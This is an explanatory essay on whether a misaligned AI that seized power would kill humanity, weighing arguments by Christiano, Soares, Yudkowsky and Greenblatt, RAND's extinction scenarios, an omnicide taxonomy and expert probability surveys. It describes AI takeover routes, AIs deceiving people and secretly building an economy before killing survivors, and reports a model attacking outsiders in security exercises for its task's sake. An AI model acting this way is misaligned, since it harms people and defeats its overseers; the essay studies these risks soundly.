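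Christiano agreed that an AI wouldn't get such values automatically, but in an exchange under the post he objected to the idea that it would have no kindness at all. By kindness he means the share of its resources that an agent would use to help weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humans would give well over a millionth of theirs. People kill cows, but they gain something by it, and he doubts they would do it for an arbitrarily small gain. By that estimate, someone who is 90% sure that an AI would give less than a trillionth is predicting that it will be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only comparable minds anyone has examined.

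His case also depends on how training forms a mind. A tiny amount of kindness barely affects how well a mind performs, so neither evolution nor training is likely to remove it. Whether a mind has any is therefore largely an accident, and a mind with many messy preferences has more chances to have some. Suppose an AI has a thousand small preferences, each with a 0.1% chance of being kind. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If instead either all are kind or none are, the chance is still 0.1%.

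Christiano thinks people's kindness is some evidence that AIs will be kind, even though people's love of ice cream is no reason to expect AIs to love it. People would only think to ask about ice cream because they happen to like it, but any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to them.

Yudkowsky traces human kindness to a long list of accidents. People needed to trade favours, for example, and weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and family ties. He concludes that an AI would be very unlikely to end up the same way. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If ten separate things each made people a bit kinder, then other minds probably have some sources of kindness of their own. Developers, for example, reward models for helping people and train them to imitate humans, many of whom are kind.

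He found one argument on the other side more convincing. Evolution shaped human motives while people's ancestors were fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and might train its kindness away. Christiano thinks this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training. It might be, because concern for bystanders can get in the way of a hard task. In the security exercises of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders when it had good reason to think they were real, but sparing them would have meant giving up its approach to the task. An AI with the whole solar system at its disposal would give up far less by sparing people, so a model that attacked outsiders in the exercises could still spare humanity.

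In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he could see the chance that an AI would care a little falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

### Would people survive its kindness?

Soares thinks it is almost as hard to make an AI care slightly about weak creatures as to align it fully, mainly because there are so many ways to care about them. An AI might set aside a trillionth of its resources to grant people's wishes, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

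Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become wiser creatures that understood friendship. An AI that valued something like people might prefer an improved version of them. Soares expects it to build what he calls a facsimile of humanity, and he counts that as killing everyone.

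This applies even if sparing people would take very few resources. Suppose the AI gives a score of 1 to keeping a person as they are and 1.1 to an edited copy that uses the same food and space. However little the person needed, the AI would replace them with the copy, because the same resources would produce a higher score.

Christiano replied that most people who wanted to help a creature would ask it what it wanted. If it said that the proposed help was as bad as being murdered, they would try something else. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who was unsure how to help some aliens could just leave them alone. A comment on Soares's earlier post suggested that an AI might learn from human culture a general respect for other creatures' boundaries. This wouldn't lead it to create humans, but it would give it a reason not to harm the ones already here.

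That is a good answer to the stories about wishes, because leaving people alone takes much less understanding of what is good for them. It is a weaker answer to the edited copies, since an AI that wants to improve people doesn't want to leave them alone. The exchange made Soares somewhat more open to the idea that a misaligned AI would preserve existing people but alter them to suit itself. He thought the argument might justify giving this a probability of at least one in a thousand.

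### Does a little care mean a little share?

In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against expecting an AI with 5% human values to leave 5% of the universe to humans. An AI that has some human values, they write, is different from one that has all of them but gives them a low weight.

In their most extreme example, a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, but the example shows how one missing value can spoil a future that contains all the others. They also imagine an AI with drives resembling curiosity and a wish to conserve nature. It might preserve humanity after editing out whatever it disliked, as conservationists might remove agonising parasites from nature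 if they could. Even an AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them, because they are the most numerous animals.

Slight care might still keep people alive, even though these examples show that it wouldn't guarantee them a good future. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that loses one point for each person it kills, gains ten for each star it gives to humans and gains a thousand for each star it uses itself. It would never give humans a star. But killing all eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, and it would have to use eight million stars to earn those back, so it would spare people if that meant giving up fewer than eight million stars.

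The reader puts about a 1% chance on an AI having preferences like these after a takeover, because developers who had managed to make it care about actual people would probably have prevented the takeover too. A takeover is evidence that alignment went badly, but wanting power and being willing to kill everyone are different faults, and training could produce the first without the second. Many human conquerors, for example, have wanted to rule people rather than wipe them out.

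### Could someone else make it worthwhile?

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if someone else cared and could reward it.

#### Alien customers

An AI that spread through space might eventually meet aliens willing to trade for living humans or for records of their brains. A commenter asked Soares why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there may be many kinds of aliens, so some might care even if the average one didn't. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them. But stored brain states don't need farmland or a livable climate, so unless the aliens insisted on people who had never died, the AI could scan everyone, kill them and sell the scans.

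#### Partners it never meets

Suppose two identical robots in separate rooms must each decide whether to help the other. They can't communicate, but each knows that the other will reason in exactly the same way. If each robot gains more from being helped than it loses by helping, both do better by helping.

Some people extend this reasoning to a very large universe, where many distant minds might think somewhat alike. Each could do a little for what the others value, expecting them to do the same. Researchers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. Christiano thinks it could make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters greatly to an evolved civilisation. Soares says it has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

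The robots cooperate because their choices are linked. People who launch an AI they don't understand can't make the decision to launch it depend on how it will treat them later, so the AI can betray them without losing anything. Any reward for sparing people would have to come from someone far more capable than present-day humans.

#### A test it might be taking

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that future humans reward AIs for sparing people. If people somewhere succeed in building an aligned superintelligence, they could use it to run convincing simulations of civilisations that are about to lose control of their AI. They would give ten real planets to a simulated AI that takes over but permanently binds itself to leave people alone, while one that harms them would get, at best, a computer to run on. An AI that takes over in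 the real world couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations.

Let *p* be the AI's probability that it is in a simulation. Sparing people gains it ten planets if it is and loses it one planet, the Earth, if it isn't. So it should spare them if

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means that *p* must be above 1/11, or about 9%. The AI would have to commit itself before it became clever enough to tell the difference. Matolcsi accepts that delaying its expansion might lose it much more than one planet, and says the reward could grow to match.

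Successful civilisations would have to run enough tests to make the threat of failing one credible. If only one civilisation in a million succeeded, each successful one would need to run about 100,000 simulations to bring *p* up to 1/11. That may be possible for a civilisation that owns galaxies. But Soares suspects that humanity's fate is already close to settled, and imagines that success might now require 75 lucky coin tosses in a row. Each successful civilisation would then need to run nearly four billion trillion simulations, with ten planets promised for each simulation. Matolcsi answers that the tests could come from any civilisation roughly like ours, including one whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago, when success might have been much more likely.

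Commenters raised two other problems. A victorious AI could run its own simulations, in which young AIs benefit from ignoring humans. And people who had safely reached a wonderful future might not want to give up planets to keep a promise someone made in 2024. One of Matolcsi's own doubts is that an AI might not take the simulation idea seriously.

### Why critics call this a last hope

One commenter on Soares's post compared relying on aliens and distant partners to a "Hail Mary", the desperate long pass at the end of an American football game. Almost nothing people do now would make such a rescue more likely, and hoping for one could distract them from preventing the takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with an analogy in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of their supplement. If you saw a friend about to drink poison, you would shout that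 it will kill them. A genius doctor might conceivably save their life and leave them paralysed, but that is no reason to drink it.

The people who take these rescues seriously mostly agree with this criticism. Greenblatt has said it would be insane to depend on them, and Matolcsi says that building a misaligned AI would still be a terrible idea. So the criticism is right about what people should do, but it doesn't show that the rescues won't happen. Another commenter drew a comparison with climate change, saying that activists shouldn't claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone, even though missing it would be bad.

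### When a little care isn't enough

A slight preference for keeping people alive would protect them only if sparing them took very little time or resources. If the AI were impatient or racing a rival, even a month's delay could outweigh that preference. An AI might also care slightly about people but never act on it. This seems less likely than with most small priorities, because an AI that has just taken over has to decide what to do about people.

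Slight concern for people would do very little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. Matolcsi says an AI hoping for a reward probably wouldn't drop nuclear bombs on Papua New Guinea for no reason, but it might well bomb the United States if that improved its chance of winning. Greenblatt thinks only a strong concern for people would greatly reduce these deaths.

Messy training could also produce a slight preference against people. Greenblatt notes that humans are prominent in an AI's training, so it might want to change them in ways that amount to death. He thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its values would probably end up caring about something less specific than what happens to the people now alive.

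### Greenblatt's estimate

In September 2025, Greenblatt combined these possibilities to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He counts people as dead if an AI uploads them or drastically changes them against their will. He uses "extinction" to mean that the takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years.

He starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or from outside. He puts the chance that a small motive fails, through impatience, a race or neglect, at 20%. That gives about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that the AI has such a motive and the motive is enough to keep people alive. He then allows a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, with a weight of more than one part in a thousand, which lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%. He also allows for the possibility that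 the AI doesn't want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at about 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

He adds the other two causes separately.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |
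| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The takeover figures apply to cases where industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points. Overall, he expects about 51% of people to die.

The most disputed input is the 85%. Greenblatt doesn't show exactly how he gets a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion, but it matches the 15% chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone, and he thinks everyone would die in that case. If *m* is the chance of a motive, and the other causes still produce extinction in about 10.6% of the remaining cases, then

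chance of extinction ≈ (1 − *m*) + 0.106*m*.

The table shows what happens if *m* changes and 35% of people still die whenever humanity survives.

| Chance that the AI has some motive to spare people | Extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 42% |
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 24% | 51% |
| 50% (the lowest Christiano could see) | 55% | 71% |
| 12.5% (the reader of Greenblatt's notes) | 89% | 93% |

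Changing this one number brings Greenblatt's forecast close to MIRI's. The reader arrived at 10–15% by adding guesses about the AI's own preferences, distant partners and aliens, and nobody has a good way to measure any of them. Greenblatt has also lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover, which he put at about a third in an earlier comment to Soares. He describes the 2025 estimate as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

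The top row depends less on that argument. Even if every AI that took over had some motive to spare people, these figures imply that about two in five people would still die, mostly because of the takeover itself.

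## Could it kill every last person?

A takeover that killed half of humanity would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave four billion people alive. Many people accept that AI could do terrible damage but doubt that it could kill everyone. They argue that people are too numerous, live in too many places and adapt too well.

A global catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. According to *No Place to Hide?*, researchers usually call an event a global catastrophe if it kills at least 10% of the world's population within months to years. At that minimum, about 800 million people would die and more than seven billion would survive.

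History also supports the objection. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that the influenza of 1918 killed 1–5% of the world's people. Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, but even these left survivors. One estimate, based on how long humans and their close relatives have lasted, puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. But an advanced AI might deliberately search for survivors, which no natural disaster does.

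### Why extinction needs its own argument

In an October 2026 failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki ask how a harmful process could spread and which barriers might stop it. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. Someone who has shown that AI could bring down power grids and governments still has to explain why the remaining people couldn't intervene, adapt or survive somewhere. Even a disaster that left too few people able to have children wouldn't yet be extinction, because those still alive might find a remedy.

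They express this as a formula, which is simplest when applied to extinction alone. Let *p* be the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and *Q* the chance that humanity then avoids extinction. The chance of extinction by that route is

*p* × (1 − *Q*).

If *p* is 20% and *Q* is 99%, the answer is 0.2%. If *Q* is 50%, the answer is 10%, which is fifty times as high although the catastrophe is no more likely. So two people can agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still disagree widely on how likely extinction is. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate either number. They add a separate term for outcomes that people reach without such a catastrophe.

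Several things could make *Q* low. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that some people spend months cut off from everyone else, and some have several years' food stored. To kill all of them directly, a disaster would have to be everywhere at once, travel wherever people go, or involve someone deliberately trying to reach everybody. A hostile AI would be the third kind. It could anticipate how people planned to survive and act against those plans, so past disasters are a poor guide to whether anyone would survive.

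### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer explains how he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate).

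They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to target everyone or to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly because crops would fail. Other modellers expect a milder effect on the climate, and even under the higher estimate, around three billion people would survive.

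Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities that isolated themselves would be the main obstacle for an AI, because it would have to reach them separately. Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but in passages of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers say they couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out.

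Of the three scenarios, geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The researchers thought people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in bringing it about, so this scenario's connection to AI is the weakest of the three.

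The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail without all four. He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that had them all, perhaps unintentionally. Overall, he thinks extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but that it isn't absurd to think AI could do it. He opposes halting AI development and would rather cut nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and watch more closely for pandemics.

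No current system seems close to meeting the requirements on the list. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. But Vermeer says people are unprepared for a malicious AI spread across the world, according to 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*.

RAND's work is useful for identifying specific obstacles to extinction, but less so for judging the limits of what a superintelligence could do. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think the greatest direct risk of extinction may come from technologies nobody has developed yet, which RAND could hardly have studied. The RAND team also acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to later disasters. Its finding that each method would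 probably leave survivors is therefore only partly reassuring.

### Does it have to happen all at once?

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had overlooked an easier route, in which an AI takes control first and kills people afterwards. People who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone they mean to rule. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country then surrendered. An AI could take control in a similar way, by showing its strength and disabling whoever could resist. It could then kill people by any method and at any speed, so it wouldn't need a single decisive blow.

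RAND and its critics are partly answering different questions. RAND mostly asked whether an AI could wipe out humanity in an attack while people still ran the world and could fight back. The Observatory asks whether an AI that already ruled the world could kill the survivors. Under the resource argument, an AI could also make the Earth uninhabitable without targeting anyone.

The answer to the Observatory's question depends heavily on how much time the AI has. Suppose an attack left 800,000 people alive, and the AI's machines found and killed half of the survivors every year. After 20 years, fewer than one person would be left on average. These numbers are invented, and real survivors would become harder to find as the easiest ones to reach died. But an AI that nobody could challenge could keep searching indefinitely, so isolation would protect people from it much less well than it protects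 them from a disease that dies out.

The AI would still need a reason to search for the last survivors. Rotterdam shows that a conquest can require few deaths, but not that the conqueror will go on to kill everyone. An AI with no interest in people might leave a few thousand of them in the mountains until it wanted the land, unless it feared they would build a rival. The Observatory says only that an AI in control could cause extinction if it wished to. Its reply therefore suggests that extinction would be much easier to achieve after a takeover, but not necessarily that the AI would have much more reason to cause it.

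The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence could use technologies other than the three RAND chose. One reader answered that even such an AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should begin by naming a strategy RAND had missed. That is a fair request of someone who is nearly certain of extinction, but it asks too much of someone who only says extinction is possible, since people in 1850 couldn't have named nuclear weapons as a danger.

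### Could it happen without anyone meaning it?

RAND's researchers say extinction wouldn't be plausible in any of their scenarios unless someone intended it. This seems to contradict the resource argument, in which people may die as a side effect.

But their reason for requiring intent assumes that humans are still in charge. They think geoengineering on the necessary scale couldn't happen by accident because whoever did it would have to hide it from human observers. After a takeover, an AI wouldn't need to hide it. It could heat the planet as a by-product of its industry, and the people who noticed couldn't stop it.

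Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this kind of threat a habitat risk. It destroys the conditions people need, so it doesn't have to reach them one by one.

Adapting would help people for a while. If waste heat from industry had warmed the planet by 11 °C, some people might live near the poles, but two more doublings of energy use would raise the warming to about 40 °C. If energy use doubled every year, moving to the poles would gain people about two years. They would last much longer if the AI stopped expanding its industry or moved it into space in the meantime. Sealed shelters might keep some people alive even on a ruined planet, but only if the occupants could maintain them indefinitely and the AI had no use for the site or the materials.

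### Which premises do RAND's findings weaken?

RAND's findings mainly weaken the step from most people dying to everyone dying, which the seven premises don't include. They make it hard to believe that an AI could cause extinction with one attack while people still run the world. Greenblatt's low figure for extinction during the takeover itself, 5%, is consistent with this.

They also weaken the control premise somewhat. An AI that had to win by force would need to control physical systems and trick people into helping it, and each would give people a chance to stop it. But this matters less if people hand over control themselves, as governments do in *AI 2027*.

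RAND's study makes the independence premise more important, but neither strengthens nor weakens it. RAND agrees with AI Impacts that an AI would stop running if it killed its maintainers too early. In RAND's pathogen scenario, the AI would probably stop running before it could reach the last isolated communities. The study doesn't settle when AI systems will be able to operate without people.

RAND's analysis doesn't refute the conflict premise, because it didn't cover an automated industry expanding after a takeover. If anything, its geoengineering result supports the premise by showing that people can't adapt to every change in the climate.

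Vermeer's team assumed an AI that aims to exterminate humanity and asked what would follow, so the study has almost no bearing on capability, drive, indifference or the lack of a reprieve. The imagined AI is more hostile than the resource argument requires, and in one respect more dangerous, because it would go after survivors who weren't in its way.

### Who would have intended it?

Taking over and using up the Earth is only one way AI could lead to everyone's death. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill. It uses "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans, and it includes a story for each category to answer people who ask how AI might cause extinction.

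| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Does AI end up in power? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | An economy run by machines takes over the land that grows people's food | Yes |
| States | Automated armies escalate a conflict that leaders can't stop | No |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a biological weapon | No |
| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity dead plan an attack with AI's help | No |
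| AI itself | AI systems seize power, stop needing people and then kill the survivors | Yes |

The categories cover every case, since someone either intends to kill or doesn't. Critch and Tsimerman put each scenario in the first category that fits, so the categories don't overlap.

The story in which nobody intends to kill is closest to the resource argument, where human deaths are a side effect, and it doesn't include a coup. Robots gain legal rights, take nearly all the jobs and come to outnumber human voters. Covering fields with solar panels then becomes more profitable than farming them, and people can't afford the remaining food. Machines kill those who revolt, but most of the others starve or die of pollution. The story's dates already look too early. Humanoid robots become common in it from 2027, but Counterpoint Research expected companies to ship only about 50,000 in all of 2026.

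An AI that took power by force would belong in a different category, even if it later killed most people by accident. Critch and Tsimerman borrow a principle from the law of homicide and count all the deaths as intentional if the killer meant to kill a few people but ended up killing nearly everyone. The resource argument therefore falls into one of two categories, depending on whether the AI deliberately kills anyone while acquiring resources.

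In the stories about states, institutions and individuals, the AI could be doing what its operators want. Making AI obedient wouldn't prevent those deaths, and might make some of them easier to cause. But those stories largely fail to answer RAND's objection, because a war or an attack could kill most of humanity and still leave a few isolated communities alive.

The story about AI's own intentions goes further. Two AI systems win a war with the help of human allies, then keep the survivors comfortable and entertained while secretly building an economy that doesn't need them. By the time it is ready, nobody is outside the systems' control, and they harvest all living things, including the remaining people, for fuel and building materials.

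## How likely do experts think this is?

People who work on AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI ending in disaster. Published answers range from less than 0.01% to 99.9%, partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they define "doom" differently. Some mean extinction, while others mean disempowerment or any civilisation-scale catastrophe. Many also include harm that people might deliberately cause with AI.

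### What do AI researchers say?

The most quoted figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a way that was about as lasting and as serious. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), 1,321 people answered it. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

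The question sets no date and doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment. It also covers cases where a terrorist uses AI to make a virus. So a researcher who answered 5% must think the chance that AI will kill everyone for resources is at most 5%, and may think it is far lower.

Some researchers object to the question itself. Computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he declined to take part because the questions presupposed the risk. Grace answers the main complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and she and her colleagues checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others. This check helps address bias in who responded, but it can't show that the respondents have any special knowledge of extinction.

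For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Rather than ask for probabilities, they included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. O'Donovan and colleagues see these results as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets.

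The two surveys can be reconciled, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance, expect it to be decades away, and worry more about fake news at the next election. Opinion may also have changed since 2024. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But they could favour that policy because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks rather than extinction.

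Other groups give different answers, partly because they have different dangers in mind. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of 111 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of leading the world in AI. They were thinking largely of misuse, since 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a version of Grace's question with a mean of 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so they were not a random sample, and the organisers had changed the question's wording slightly.

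### What do professional forecasters say?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections. They made forecasts, argued in teams for months and revised their numbers, but this did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

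The tournament ended just before ChatGPT came out, so it is now mainly of historical interest. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which both groups had given less than a 10% chance. This is a reason to distrust their forecasts of how fast AI improves, but a weaker reason to distrust their views on whether a very capable AI would kill anyone.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, LEAP. One of its results, on the pace of AI progress rather than extinction, shows how easily a survey figure can be misreported. The institute first reported a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But it had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best, and 23% was the average prediction. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out, and the institute corrected its wording.

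### Coxon's resignation and other personal estimates

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on the first stage of training models. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Common Dreams reports that he also said many colleagues privately fear AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Giving up such a job is good evidence that he means it, but he described a fear without attaching a probability to it.

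The figure in the headlines came from Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, who wrote in response to Coxon that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She has a point, though she moves his deadline up to 2030. Hubinger works closely with advanced models and may know things outsiders don't, but he gave no calculation in his post. His figure is also hard to reconcile with the resource argument if Lee is right that AI will probably need human workers for another fifty years.

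Christiano's estimates depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. In 2023 he gave a 46% chance that people would irreversibly spoil their future within ten years of building powerful AI, a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 20% chance that most people would die within those ten years, with only about half of that 20% coming from a takeover. Lists of p(doom), including the one in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), usually give the 46%, but none of the three figures is an estimate of extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that in September 2026 Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, which is also not an estimate of extinction.

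Lists also differ on Geoffrey Hinton's estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–20%, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50%. Both numbers come from Hinton, who has said that his own impression is above 50% but that he lowers it to 10–20% to account for the opinions of people he respects.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites two other well-known estimates, one from Yoshua Bengio and one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Both are estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and Amodei's explicitly includes misuse by people and countries as well as the risk from the AI itself.

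| Who | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, including through misuse | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Bengio | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Amodei | 2023 | Catastrophe for civilisation, including through misuse | 10–25% |
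| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| MIRI's research leaders | 2025 | Extinction, if governments don't step in soon | More than 90% |

### Multiplying six premises

Most of these people never published how they reached their estimates, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did. He broke the argument for the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070. Thorstad sets them out as follows:

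1. *Possibility*: people become able to build powerful AI that plans and acts as an agent, at a price they can afford.
2. *Incentives*: they have strong reasons to build it.
3. *Alignment difficulty*: aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. *Power-seeking*: some of the misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. *Disempowerment*: the problem grows until humanity has lost all power.
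6. *Catastrophe*: losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe.

Someone who gives each premise 80% gets

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26,

or 26%. Carlsmith's own inputs in 2021 were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which give about 5%. He later raised his total to more than 10%.

The result is the probability of a catastrophic loss of power, which could happen without anyone dying. If a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, a 26% chance of losing power would mean about a 7% chance of extinction. The sixth premise is also partly a judgement about value. Thorstad points out that some philosophers would deny it, for example because wiser and more numerous beings might replace us.

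### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four routes. AI might hit a technical barrier before it becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, or people might ban the research. If neither happens, the AI's goals might lead it to leave people alive, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity dies only if all four routes fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of that is

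0.5^4 ≈ 0.06,

or about 6%.

Like Carlsmith's method, this one multiplies the chances of everything that has to go wrong, though it looks more hopeful. To get a 26% chance that all four survival routes fail, a person would have to think each was a little over 70% likely to fail. Few people who call all six of Carlsmith's premises "quite likely" would notice that this commits them to a similar view.

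#### When the steps overlap

Carlsmith's premises overlap, like the seven in the resource argument, and this raises the result. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be hard to control, in which case each of the six has a 95% chance of being true. Otherwise each has a 65% chance. The average is still 80%, but the result is now

½ × (0.95^6 + 0.65^6) ≈ 0.41.

The survival routes also tend to fail together. If the hard and easy cases are equally likely, and each of four routes has an 80% chance of failing in the hard case and a 20% chance in the easy one, each route's average chance of failing is still 50%. But the chance that all four fail is 21%, compared with 6% if they were independent.

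Carlsmith deals with this by asking for the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the probabilities is then correct, provided people really make that assumption. Yudkowsky has long argued that people given a list of steps don't raise the later probabilities nearly enough. For example, someone who assumes the world is full of powerful misaligned machines should think it more likely that some will seek power than someone who doesn't assume this.

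#### When the list is longer

Splitting an argument into more steps can also lower the final probability. If Carlsmith had cut each of his six premises in two and a reader still gave every step 80%, the result would be 0.8^12, or about 7%. To stay at 26%, the reader would need to give each smaller step about 89%. Similarly, someone impressed by RAND's work on how hard it would be to reach every survivor might add that difficulty as a fifth survival route. Giving that route even odds would cut the estimate from 6% to 3%.

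Multiplying the probabilities of several premises makes low answers easier to reach than high ones. If the resource argument's seven premises are independent and each has a 27% chance of being true, the result is about 0.01%, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives as the upper limit of Yann LeCun's estimate. Reaching 99% would require about 99.9% for every premise. This is a problem for people who are nearly certain of disaster, unless they can show that most of the premises tend to be true together, which is roughly what MIRI believes. Carlsmith's method also covers only one route to disaster, and a complete estimate would have to add wars and engineered diseases.

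### Why do informed people disagree so much?

Koçak and colleagues studied where podcast guests' arguments about existential risk diverge. They separated root disagreements from ones that would disappear if the speakers settled something else. Claims about cause and effect made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the root disagreements. Claims about current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements.

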